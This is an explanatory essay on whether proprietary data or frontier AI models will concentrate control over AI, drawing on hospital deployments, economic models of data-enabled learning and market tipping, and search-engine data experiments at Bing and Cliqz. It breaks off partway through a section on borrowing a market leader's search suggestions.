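# Whether proprietary domain data or frontier models will concentrate control over advanced AI

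## What would it mean for data or models to concentrate control over AI?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, much of it text from the internet, that other people can adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models, and so do many assistants that banks, law firms and hospitals build for their staff. Only a few organisations can make the most capable models, but many organisations hold records that no model maker has ever had. Economists, lawyers and competition authorities disagree about whether owning the best model or owning data that nobody else has will give an organisation more power as AI spreads.

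Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that can summarise a patient's history before an appointment, answer a doctor's questions about it and draft a letter. The hospital needs both data and a model, so it rents a model, connects it to its patient records and gives its doctors access to the result. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example, ChatEHR, which Stanford's own hospital staff built into the electronic record system and opened to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians in September 2025.

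### From the chip to the ward

The supply chain for such an assistant begins with chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors used to train and run AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced of them. Neither has any contact with the patients or doctors, but their control over supply lets them decide which customers get chips first in a shortage.

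A model maker buys or rents thousands of these chips and uses them to train a foundation model. In the long first stage, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, to improve the predictions. In later stages, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the software reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing power alone behind Google's 2023 model Gemini Ultra. Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Most makers of frontier models, the most capable foundation models at a given time, keep that file secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Makers of open-weight models publish the file so that anyone can download and run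 the model.

Someone then has to run the trained model to produce output, which is called inference. Sellers usually charge for inference by the token, a short piece of text. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 per 100,000 tokens of output from its GPT-4o model, which was close to its estimated cost, according to Korinek and Vipra. The host, often a large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, owns the machines, so any patient details in a question pass through them.

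The application sits between the doctor and the model. Stanford's application fetches the part of the record that the doctor selects, fits it into the amount of text the model can take in at once (the context window), sends it with the question and displays the reply. Its router can reach models from any vendor and handles all the logging, according to Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform*. An earlier tool at the same hospital offered staff 18 models from five makers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Economists call using several suppliers at once multi-homing.

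The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. It holds the patient records, the standing instructions to the model and the logs, and it decides who may log in. Stanford also keeps a set of test questions with clinician-checked answers for each routine task it automates, and staff rerun the tests whenever a maker updates or retires a model. The maker decides when that happens, but the hospital can detect what changed and choose which model to use next. Shah and colleagues recommend this arrangement as a way for hospitals to "maintain agency".

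A hospital can go further and take the model maker out of daily operations. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel describe in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* how the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels did this. The hospital runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its own $400,000 server, which has eight Nvidia chips and no internet connection. Over five months, 1,028 staff members used it. Griot and colleagues estimate that smaller models, which could handle many of the same tasks, need hardware costing less than $50,000. Alibaba cannot read the questions or switch the model off, but its training still shapes how the model behaves.

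### Training data and input data

Patient records can enter the assistant in two ways. The hospital can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Korinek and Vipra give the example of a healthcare provider that adapts GPT-4 with its data on past treatment patterns. The records are then training data and change the model's parameters. Or the hospital can leave the model unchanged and attach the relevant record to each question as input data. The Stanford and Brussels assistants both work the second way. The Brussels software adds up to 20 of the patient's documents to the doctor's question, within a limit of 50,000 characters. If a hospital using this method changes models, its records will work just as well with the new one.

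In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans treats training data, input data and AI predictions as traded in separate markets. Training data affects entry, because a firm without it may be unable to build a competitive product. Its owners have a reason to withhold it even at a good price, because the buyer might use it to displace them. Input data affects how well existing firms perform. Gans argues that sharing it changes how intensely they compete but not the structure of the market. He expects the persistence of market power to depend heavily on whether firms can trade data with one another.

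A million old records from other hospitals might serve as training data for a model that reads chest scans, and work as well as the hospital's own archive. But no number of those records could tell a doctor what a patient's potassium level was this morning. That reading is input data, which has no substitute but is useful only for that one patient. Training data can improve a product for every customer at once, though it often has substitutes. Many people who argue that "data is power" don't specify which kind they mean, and they need to.

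### Measuring concentration

Market concentration means how far sales are gathered in few firms. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with 25% each score 4 × 625 = 2,500, while three firms with 60%, 30% and 10% score 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader in the second market contributes 3,600 of the 4,600 points. A single seller scores the maximum, 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is four in the first market and about 2.2 in the second. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies a market between 1,000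 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

By that standard, four AI companies with equal sales form a highly concentrated market however hard they compete, because the index measures only how sales are distributed. The score also depends on how the market is defined. A hospital that insists on a frontier model has a handful of sellers to choose from, while one that will accept a slightly weaker model has many more. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. If the market is access to one patient's file, the hospital may be the only seller, which gives the maximum score of 10,000, even though it holds close to none of the world's medical records.

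### Revenue and control

Sales are a poor guide to control, which here means the power to shape how a deployed AI system behaves, to audit it or to constrain its use. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a future in which AI companies' profits do not reflect their power. By 2045, four companies have automated about 6% of the world economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profits to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each, roughly what the most successful technology firms earn today. None of the four can dictate prices, but Goldstein and Salib still call them "immensely powerful".

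The Brussels hospital is a small example of the same gap. It buys no tokens from Alibaba, so the deployment adds nothing to any measure of Alibaba's share of the inference market, but Alibaba's training choices still affect every answer the doctors get.

Shaping is the part of control the model maker and the hospital most obviously share. The maker decides during training what the model can do, what it refuses and how it behaves by default. The hospital writes the standing instructions, selects the records and chooses among models.

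Auditing a system means finding out what it does and why. Stanford used its logs and patient records to estimate that an average summary contained 0.73 statements that the patient's file did not support and 1.60 that contradicted it. A model maker could not have made these estimates alone, because they required the patient's file. But a hospital that rents a closed model cannot examine its parameters or training data, so it may never learn why the errors occur.

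Constraining means limiting or stopping use. Stanford lets only staff who have completed training use the assistant. A model maker can turn a customer away or retire a model that the customer relies on, and a host can shut off the machines. A government may be able to order any of them to limit or stop use. A party with one of these powers may lack another. For example, the host that can stop the assistant within a minute may not know whether its summaries are accurate.

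### The data view and the model view

People who expect power to gather around data can build their case from five premises.

1. Rival models are becoming close substitutes. Economists call the process commoditisation: price competition removes most of the profit, and a customer who dislikes one supplier's terms goes to the next.
2. Model makers have all trained on much the same public text, so a lasting difference between systems has to come from elsewhere. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, report that AI labs are exhausting public data and turning to proprietary sources, in deals that reach hundreds of millions of dollars.
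3. Proprietary domain data, meaning records about one field or business that their holder can keep from others, is hard to replace. A rival cannot scrape a hospital's files from the internet, and invented patients are an uncertain stand-in for real ones.
4. Use produces more data. If the assistant improves with doctors' corrections, the hospital benefits from data-enabled learning, the improvement of a product with data from its own customers. If one hospital's corrections also make the product better for other hospitals and so draw them in, there is a data network effect, and the leader's advantage grows with every customer.
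5. A data holder that can choose among interchangeable models sets the terms. It picks the model, keeps the logs and leaves when it is unhappy.

Supporters of this view have different data holders in mind. If hospitals, manufacturers and banks keep their own records, control ends up with thousands of institutions, each dominant only in its own small area. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, worries instead that data is a "strategic lever" for technology corporations that already dominate search, advertising and cloud services. Data would then concentrate control in a few firms, several of which also make frontier models. Without the data network effect in the fourth premise, it is hard to see how scattered records would concentrate control in any one place.

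The argument that frontier models will concentrate control starts with cost. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer. As training costs rise, fewer firms can afford them. The remaining firms would still have little power over a hospital that was content with last year's model, so the argument also assumes that customers will pay for greater capability. If the best model catches a dangerous drug interaction that the runner-up misses, a lower price does not make the runner-up a real substitute.

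The third premise is that general capability makes special data less scarce, which reverses the data view. A strong enough model might learn how a particular hospital works from a few pages of input, without an archive of past cases. The hospital supplies the patient's own record because the assistant is useless without it.

Fourth, a lead may reinforce itself, because the best lab can use its own models to build the next ones faster, as Korinek and Vipra describe. Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues add in *Who will provide AI to the world?* that customers have a reason to stay, because developers adapt their applications to one model's quirks and then find it costly to switch. Finally, a lab can decide who gets its best model, which the OECD lists among the risks to competition. If these premises hold, a few companies could decide what the hospital's assistant will and won't do, what it costs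 and whether it continues to exist, and every other hospital would be dealing with the same companies.

### Two rival answers

Goldstein and Salib doubt that models or user data will concentrate the market. They first argue that followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a stronger model for just over $5 million. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made such a cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this, but reply that OpenAI's figure also excludes research and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's method. They also cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, which would reduce the cost of matching a $100 million model to $12.5 million after two years.

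Goldstein and Salib's second argument is about the data network effect. They say models now improve mainly through practice on problems that engineers design, so data from users is "to a first approximation, irrelevant". They allow that user data could matter again once models learn physical trades such as electrical work, which has to be practiced in real buildings. Alden Abbott (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from competition law in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*. In competition law, an advantage counts as a barrier only if it durably keeps rivals from entering and expanding, and Abbott denies that data does this in generative AI. However, Goldstein and Salib set aside the market for training data, so their argument mostly doesn't cover a hospital's archive. They argue much more directly against the model view.

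Others accept that AI will concentrate power but expect this to happen in chips or distribution. Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI-type processors in 2023, according to figures the OECD cites, and that share alone adds 8,100 points to the index. The three largest cloud companies together had 74% of their market. Even if they had split it equally, they would have scored about 1,825, just over the threshold for high concentration. Goldstein and Salib concede that these markets look more concentrated than the one for models, and that a firm elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains that model makers lose to competition. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), the text of an address to a gathering at the European Parliament, lists distribution with computing power and data among the things that powerful firms already control.

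Distribution is how a product reaches its users, and in a hospital it runs through the record software. The Brussels team wanted its assistant to open inside Epic, the American record system the hospital's doctors already use, so that they would not have to switch between programs. Epic allows outside applications. A record-software company that blocked them and offered only its own assistant, built on a rented model, could decide which AI the doctors use without owning either a frontier model or the patients' records.

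## When does having more data give a firm a lasting lead?

A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, because each owner can call more people. Economists call this a network effect. It protects the leading network, because a rival with no subscribers gives customers no one to call, even if its handsets are better. People who expect data to concentrate power often treat the data network effect as equally strong.

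A hospital that buys an AI assistant benefits from other hospitals' use of it only through what the vendor learns from their corrections. In *Data-enabled learning*, the economists Hagiu and Wright (2021) argue that this kind of learning usually protects a leader less well than an ordinary network effect does. A new vendor can buy data elsewhere or write a better algorithm, whereas a new telephone company has to win callers. The leading vendor also has to keep cleaning and securing its data and improving its software, or the learning stops. The advantage can also shrink, as it has in speech recognition, where better AI and public datasets have removed most of the value of learning from a firm's own customers.

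### Two firms and a learning curve

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, work out when a head start in data decides who wins. In their model, an incumbent (I) and an entrant (E) compete in one period after another, without end. Both pay the same cost to serve a customer, and each sets a new price every period. Customers all have the same tastes and buy whichever product gives them more value for the price. A customer of firm i gets a product worth

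s_i + f_i(min{N_i, N̄_i})

Here s_i is the product's quality without any customer data. N_i is the number of periods in which the firm has made sales, which measures how much data it has. The learning curve f_i converts that data into extra quality. Learning stops at N̄_i, so the formula uses the smaller of N_i and N̄_i.

A firm that is behind can catch up by selling cheaply, even below cost, because each period of sales brings data that improves its product later. How far it will cut its price depends on how much it values later profits. The model expresses this with a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1: a dollar of profit next period is worth δ dollars today. Now imagine that one firm wins every period from today on, and take the average of the extra quality its data would provide, with more weight on earlier periods:

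L_i = (1 − δ) × [f_i(N_i) + δ f_i(N_i + 1) + δ² f_i(N_i + 2) + …]

Once the firm reaches N̄_i, f_i stays at its maximum. By Proposition 1 of the 2020 draft, the entrant wins every period if

s_E + L_E ≥ s_I + L_I

and the incumbent wins every period otherwise. Hagiu and Wright write the same condition as s_E − s_I ≥ Δ, where Δ = L_I − L_E is the incumbent's advantage from data. Their version splits each sum at the point where learning stops, since every later term has the same f_i, but the two are equal.

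So the firm with more data today doesn't necessarily win. The firm that would create more value over the whole future wins, which makes the outcome efficient (Proposition 4), even though whoever wins once keeps winning. The model can't predict how concentrated a market will become, because all its customers choose alike and one firm therefore serves everybody from the start. But it can show whether data determines which firm that is.

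### An entrant with no data

Suppose δ is 0.9 and each period of sales adds 2 units of quality, up to a ceiling of 10 after five periods. The incumbent has reached the ceiling and the entrant has no data. Then L_I is 10 and L_E is 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × 4 + …) = 7.37. Although data puts the incumbent 10 units ahead today, its advantage from data is only 2.63, so an entrant whose basic product is 3 units better will win.

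The entrant wins by selling at a loss. The incumbent can offer to sell at cost, and the entrant has to match the value customers would get from that offer. The entrant's product is 3 units better without data, but in the first period it is 10 units behind in learning. That makes it 7 units worse overall, so the entrant charges 7 below cost. The table also gives its later prices, along with those of an entrant that learns faster. The faster learner's basic product only equals the incumbent's, but it gains 3 units a period, up to 15.

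| Periods the entrant has already won | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price minus cost, better basic product | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Price minus cost, faster learner | −10 | −7 | −4 | −1 | +2 | +5 |

The entrant with the better product loses 16 units per customer before it earns anything, and its total discounted profit is 3.7. The faster learner loses 22 and makes 10.6. Faster learning alone would not have been enough. An entrant that gained 5 units a period but stopped at the same ceiling of 10 would have an L_E of 8.55 and would lose to an incumbent with an equal basic product, because it could at best match the incumbent.

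Both successful entrants need patient investors. At a δ of 0.5, the incumbent's advantage over the entrant with the better product grows from 2.63 to 8.06, and both entrants lose. They also need to be able to compete on price. If both firms had to give their products away, customers would compare only current quality, and an entrant with no data would need a basic product 10 units better than the incumbent's.

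### Learning across users and within one user

Google Maps learns across users. It collects traffic information from all its drivers and uses it to improve the forecast for each of them, including new ones. The data view relies on this data network effect. A smart thermostat such as Google's Nest learns mostly within one user. It works out when a household likes the heating on, which gives other households no reason to buy the same thermostat. But a household that changes brands has to train the new device from scratch, so the longer it has used the old one, the more it loses by switching.

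In the model, the winning firm earns more when its product learns across users than when it learns within one user (Proposition 9), even though learning within one user creates a growing switching cost. The condition for winning is the same in both cases (Proposition 8). Suppose the fully trained incumbent faces an entrant with an equal basic product, the same learning curve and no data. If the learning is across users, the incumbent can charge 10 above cost forever, which is worth 100 units per customer. One customer leaving doesn't noticeably improve the entrant's product, so no customer gains by switching first. If the learning is within one user, a customer who leaves starts training the entrant's product to suit them and regains the lost quality over five periods. The incumbent has to charge less to keep that customer, and its profit falls to 26 units per customer.

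This comparison assumes that no single customer is big enough to matter, which isn't true of hospitals. Hagiu and Wright note that a newcomer can sometimes get all the data it needs from a few big hospitals, farms or law firms.

Language models customised for one company are mostly like the thermostat. In the slides *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) gives the example of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's assistant for companies. A customised model improves as the company's staff use it, and what it learns doesn't go into the general model. Hagiu also asks how easily such a company could move to Anthropic's Claude. For a hospital, that depends on where the learning is stored. The hospital would lose whatever is in a model that OpenAI hosts, but it could use what is in its own instructions and test questions with the next model. Much of the learning at Stanford is in that second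 form.

A product that improves as other people use it and also as it learns one person's habits can have a network effect much like the telephone's. If a search engine learned only from its users as a whole, people could use whichever engine was best today and switch tomorrow, without guessing what anyone else would do. But if switching means giving up a personal history, they want to build that history with the engine that everyone else will be improving, so they have to guess which one that will be. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this in search, even though trying Microsoft's Bing costs nothing.

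Proposition 13 gives the size of the effect when both firms start with no data and charge nothing. Suppose other people's use adds up to 4 units of quality, a person's own use adds 3 units after one period, and δ is 0.9. If everyone expects everyone else to choose the incumbent, the entrant's basic product must be better by δ times the smaller gain, or 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. If either kind of learning is missing, the smaller gain is zero and the better product wins whatever people expect.

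A product that keeps improving while customers use it, as cloud software does, can cause the same guessing problem without any personal learning. But Hagiu and Wright doubt that most customers think this far ahead about something they can't see happening. An entrant can more easily win customers who judge only today's products. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* lists data feedback loops and user inertia among the forces that could concentrate the market for foundation models in one or a few firms, though it describes network effects in that market as weaker than in social media.

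### Markets that tip

A market tips when one firm ends up with nearly all of it. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's *Competing with Big Data* (2021), markets in which firms learn from their users tip "under very mild conditions". Customers in this model have different tastes, so two firms could in principle share the market. Prices stay fixed, and the firms take turns investing in quality. Data makes improvement cheaper: raising quality by x costs a firm

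γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is its market share in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate and α measures how much user data helps. With α at 0.4, a first small improvement costs a firm with 90% of the market 0.04 per unit of quality, while its rival with 10% pays 0.36. The leader therefore improves more, gains customers and pays even less the next time. The longer the firms compete, the smaller the range of starting positions from which both keep a share of the market, and it eventually shrinks to almost nothing. If α is 0.5 or more, a firm that has lost all its customers stops investing, because the improvement would cost more than it brought in. The winner then has little reason to innovate either.

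This is a much gloomier result than Hagiu and Wright's, and two assumptions explain most of the difference. First, prices are fixed, so an entrant can't win customers by cutting prices and accepting losses for several periods. Second, quality has no ceiling, so the leader can always keep improving. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that with a ceiling, a weaker firm that kept some customers could catch up as the leader approached it. They also consider products that lose quality over time. With α at 0.4 and γ at 1, their condition for tipping holds only if a product keeps at least about 90.5% of its quality from one period to the next. AI models go out of date quickly, so the tipping result is less secure for them than for maps.

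A firm can also use data from one market to gain a lead in another. Prüfer and Schottmüller call two markets connected if user data from one makes it cheaper to improve a product in the other. A firm that dominates the first will then enter the second, unless entry costs too much. Many Google searches were about places, so Google already knew a great deal about what users wanted from maps when it introduced its own. Publishers of paper maps had no similar data. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* predicts that firms selling general-purpose AI will offer products in health care, finance and transport to get such data. A model maker with its own AI assistant for hospitals could learn directly from doctors' corrections, which would make the hospitals' own data less scarce.

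The early history of chatbots casts doubt on the idea that data carries over so easily. Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, point out that Google and Meta had enormous amounts of user data, and that Meta arguably had the world's largest database of real chats. Yet OpenAI, which had neither company's users, produced the first big success. Google later caught up, but it had money, chips and researchers as well as data, so neither episode shows how much the data alone was worth. Manne and Auer also cite Uber and Lyft, which had no customer data when they began competing with taxi companies. They conclude that having enough data matters far more than having the most.

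Data might make firms bigger without letting any of them shut out the rest. Hagiu and Wright describe a 2019 model by Maryam Farboodi, Laura Veldkamp and colleagues in which data helps firms choose the best production technique and so make better products. The model has a vast number of small firms that take market prices as given, and it leaves out strategy and customers' decisions. It is therefore useful for studying how an industry develops as its firms accumulate data, but not for determining whether one firm could use data to keep another out.

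### Forcing the leader to share

An entrant that could buy the incumbent's data wouldn't need to fund years of losses. But firms are least willing to share data where sharing would help most. Gans reports from earlier theory that firms with more market power share less input data, and that firms also share less when they haven't committed to sharing in advance.

A government could require competing firms to share their user data. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, this gives both firms the data of all users, so the leader loses its cost advantage and the market no longer has to tip toward one firm. The leader's incentive to innovate doesn't fall, but the effect on overall welfare is ambiguous, partly because two firms now pay for innovation when otherwise only one might have. The model's numerical results suggest that sharing does more good than harm when user data matters a lot for innovation.

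Hagiu and Wright find that a law requiring an incumbent to share its data can hurt customers even before the data is shared. In the earlier example, the entrant whose basic product is 3 units better charges 7 below cost in its first period to win customers and their data. If the law will give it the incumbent's data at the end of that period, it has no reason to take that loss. It sells at cost instead, and the incumbent keeps the market for one more period at 7 above cost. Customers are 7 units worse off in that period. They don't make this up later, because the entrant then takes over and has to offer them only as much as it would have without the law. Total welfare still rises, because the two firms together gain more than customers lose.

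If the entrant's basic product is no better than the incumbent's, the same law helps customers a great deal. This entrant would not have priced below cost anyway, so customers lose nothing in the first period and gain 10 units in each later one. With these numbers, compulsory sharing hurts customers when the entrant's basic product is between 2.55 and 10 units better. If the learning is within one user, the harm begins at 1.81 units. Sharing therefore helps customers most when the trailing firm is too far behind to compete (Proposition 5). An unexpected transfer would avoid the problem altogether, but after the first one, firms would probably expect another.

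Which model fits AI better depends on whether entrants can compete on price. Model makers and software vendors charge hospitals for their products and can offer discounts, so the warning about weaker early competition applies to them. It applies less to a free consumer chatbot.

According to Hagiu and Wright, privacy rules can have a similar side effect. A rule that lets customers withhold their data does not affect an incumbent that has already learned all it can, but it slows down an entrant that still has to learn. The published version of their model, *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), also covers privacy policy and incumbents' purchases of other firms for their data.

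### What makes a data lead last

An incumbent's advantage depends heavily on how long a firm takes to learn all it can from the data. With δ still at 0.9 and the ceiling at 10 units, a fully trained incumbent has an advantage of 1.45 units over an entrant with no data if learning takes two periods, 2.63 if it takes five, and 6.05 if it takes twenty. If Goldstein and Salib are right that user data is nearly irrelevant to today's models, the curve is almost flat and the incumbent has hardly any advantage to protect. Much of the evidence on how steep the curve is in practice comes from search engines.

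Some learning curves also begin with a flat stretch, because a firm learns nothing useful from a small amount of data. A firm may then have more data than its rival and still be further from the point where learning begins. Hagiu and Wright show that if neither firm has got past this stretch, a better algorithm that lets both start learning sooner helps the one that is ahead. Once both are past it, an algorithm that lets them finish learning sooner helps the one behind, because the leader has less time to benefit from its lead (Proposition 7).

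Even a slow curve doesn't protect a firm if rivals can get equivalent data some other way. Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, argue that they can in generative AI, because developers can buy training data or use open collections. Records of how people use a particular product are harder to replace. Prüfer and Schottmüller observe that a rival could hire the leader's best engineers and still lack these records. According to Hagiu, challengers generally find a way around a leader's data advantage, except in the rare cases where its customer data is truly unique. A hospital's archive may be such an exception if a model couldn't learn the same things from any other hospital's records.

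Even a unique archive that keeps improving a hospital's assistant for decades won't give the hospital power over other hospitals if only its own doctors use the assistant. A vendor that pooled corrections from 500 hospitals, however, could offer the next hospital a better assistant than a new vendor could. The vendor would then hold the lead, although the hospitals had supplied the data, and a few of the largest hospitals might be able to end that lead by working with a rival.

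## How much is extra user data worth where it has been measured?

A vendor that pools corrections from 500 hospitals has an advantage over a newcomer only if the extra corrections make its assistant noticeably better. The best measurements of how much extra user data helps come from web search and online retail, where companies have recorded users' choices for decades.

A search engine records which results people click for each query (the words a person types) and moves the pages that satisfied earlier searchers up the list. Researchers often judge the results by the click-through rate, which in most of these studies is the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. Google handles about 90% of the world's searches and so collects far more clicks than anyone else, which means that if user data gives any firm a lasting lead, it should give Google one.

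### What Google's data would do for Bing

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses Microsoft's internal Bing logs to estimate how fast search results improve with data. It follows 43,991 queries that Bing had no record of from the previous year, tracking each one for a year as searches accumulated. Comparing common queries with rare ones would have been misleading, because many common queries, such as "facebook.com", are easy to answer. People who look up a news story on the first day may also click differently from people who look it up a week later, so the paper counts only the changes in clicks that can be attributed to a change in the top result.

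They fitted this curve to the click-through rate r of a query with n past searches:

r(n) = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

α is the click-through rate at the start, β measures how much data helps, and θ sets the shape of the curve. At θ = 0 the curve is a straight line, and as θ approaches 1 it becomes a logarithm, where each doubling of the data adds the same amount. The estimate of θ is 0.95, so the curve is nearly logarithmic, and each doubling adds roughly half a percentage point whether a query goes from 50 searches to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000. With Google's data, Bing's average click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

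A logarithmic curve never goes completely flat, so the leader always keeps some advantage, but an entrant gets much of the benefit early. If the leader has 10,000 past searches for a query and an entrant has 100, an exactly logarithmic curve would give the entrant half of the leader's learning from 1% of the data.

Better results would help Bing only if people responded to them. Allcott and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 2,354 desktop users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. Before the experiment, 96% of them used Google for most searches. When the researchers asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% of the Google users picked Bing. They offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users accepted $10. A third of those who switched kept Bing when they had to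 choose again without payment, and most of those who did said it was better than they had expected.

Another group was offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, with no instructions afterwards. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted were still using it. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back.

For some of the people who were paid to use Bing, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page. These people rated Bing's results as less relevant, but Bing's market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points compared with people who saw the normal order. That estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to a fall of 9 points.

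Allcott and colleagues then used the experiment to simulate changes to the US desktop market, counting only Google and Bing.

| Change | Bing's market share |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Google shares its search and click data | 11% |
| Users of Google's Chrome browser must choose a search engine | 12% |
| All users pay attention, know both engines' quality and can switch freely | 24% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 26% |
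| Bing is the default in every browser | 50% |

Data sharing would be worth about one cent a year to the average user. The gain is small because Bing's results would improve only slightly, users react weakly to better results, and most Google users would never try Bing to notice the improvement. Making Bing the default everywhere would move far more people to it, but at a cost equivalent to $73 per user per year, because many people would be stuck with an engine they like less.

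Allcott and colleagues call their estimates of returns to data, and the simulations that use them, speculative. The rise from 11% to 24% comes from the experiment and doesn't depend on those estimates, but the participants were richer and better educated than American adults in general, and the researchers didn't test phones. The learning curve comes entirely from new queries, few of which ever become very popular, so it has to be extrapolated to queries with millions of searches. The simulation of data sharing leaves out any response from Google.

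Several of the researchers disclose ties to the companies involved. Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and Leon Musolff have worked at Microsoft Research. Matthew Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation and has belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds. Microsoft also supplied the Bing logs. The results don't clearly favour either company, because Google would welcome the finding that sharing its data would change little, and Microsoft would welcome the finding that inattention and unfamiliarity hold Bing back.

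### The rare queries at Cliqz

A newcomer starts with much less data than Bing, a large search engine that has collected it for years. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with one such newcomer, a small search engine in Munich called Cliqz. In April 2020, Cliqz ran the same queries through the same algorithm 12 times, each time with a different amount of its click data, from 0.1% to 100%. Nothing else changed, so any difference in the results came from the data.

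The researchers sorted a week of German queries by popularity and drew 1,000 from each of five groups. They hired people to rate the top five results for 493 of these queries on a seven-point scale. The raters also saw results from Google and Bing, and didn't know which engine produced which list.

For the most popular 5% of queries, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's and stopped improving once the algorithm had about 20% of Cliqz's data. The other 95% of queries were each entered about once a week but together made up 74% of the traffic. For these, Cliqz's results were much worse than Google's or Bing's and were still improving when the algorithm had all of Cliqz's data. Cliqz's algorithm could therefore compete with Google's when it had enough clicks, but it had too few for most searches.

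The experiment shows that data caused part of the gap on rare queries, but it can't show how much of the gap Google's data would have closed, because Google also has a different algorithm and web index. Klein and colleagues conclude that making large engines share data is necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient. One of them, Jens Prüfer, also co-wrote the model in which such sharing can keep a market from tipping.

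Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, partly because the algorithm's settings came from the full data even when it ran on a fraction of it. But the way Cliqz simulated having less data could exaggerate how quickly results get worse for the rarest queries. Cliqz multiplied the number of clicks on each page by the chosen fraction and rounded down, so a page with ten clicks kept five at the 50% level, but a page with a single click lost it at every level below 100%.

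The 74% figure also depends on the size of the search engine, because rare queries make up a smaller share of a larger engine's searches. Cliqz saw only the searches of people who had installed its software, and in a small sample many fairly common queries appear just once. Bing's figure was lower, with about 39% of searches over 12 months being for queries that its users had entered fewer than 100 times, or about twice a week.

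### Small on average, large on rare cases

Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly on average, yet more data helped Cliqz a good deal with rare queries. The same kind of curve can produce both results. Suppose that the click-through rate, in percent, is

20 + log₁₀(n)

so that a query with one past search has a rate of 20% and each tenfold increase in data adds 1 percentage point. The table compares three ways of adding data. In the last column, the engine learns nothing more about a query after 10,000 searches.

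| Past searches for the query | Share of traffic | Gain from 1,000 more searches | Gain from ten times the data | Gain from ten times the data, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 30% | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 40% | 0.0004 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average over all searches | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

If the engine gets 1,000 more searches for every query, the average gain is half a point, but the rarest queries gain 3 points. An engine might get this data by buying a collection with the same number of examples of every query.

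Data from a larger rival would look different, because most of the rival's searches are also for popular queries. If the rival brings ten times as much data on every query, and quality rises with the logarithm of the data, every query improves by the same amount. Rare queries would improve more than average only if extra data had stopped improving results for popular ones, as it had at Cliqz. The curve for Bing did not level off up to about 10,000 searches, though it could beyond that.

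The gain from more data also depends on how much an engine already has. An engine with a tenth of the leader's data gains 1 point by catching up, and an engine with a thousandth gains 3. Bing is near the first case, and Cliqz was probably closer to the second. Because most of Cliqz's traffic was rare queries, even its average gain would have been substantial. So the small effect that Allcott and colleagues report for the second-largest engine doesn't mean that data is unimportant to a new one.

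### Borrowing from the market leader

A newcomer may not have to wait for its own data if it can pay for the benefit of someone else's. A large Chinese technology company did this for the suggestions that appear as a user types in its app's search bar. It paid the country's leading search engine for suggestions, mixed them with its own and ranked them all with an algorithm. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) tested what the search engine's suggestions were worth. For 108 days in 2021, the company used them for a randomly chosen half of about 2.39 million users and withheld them from the other half.

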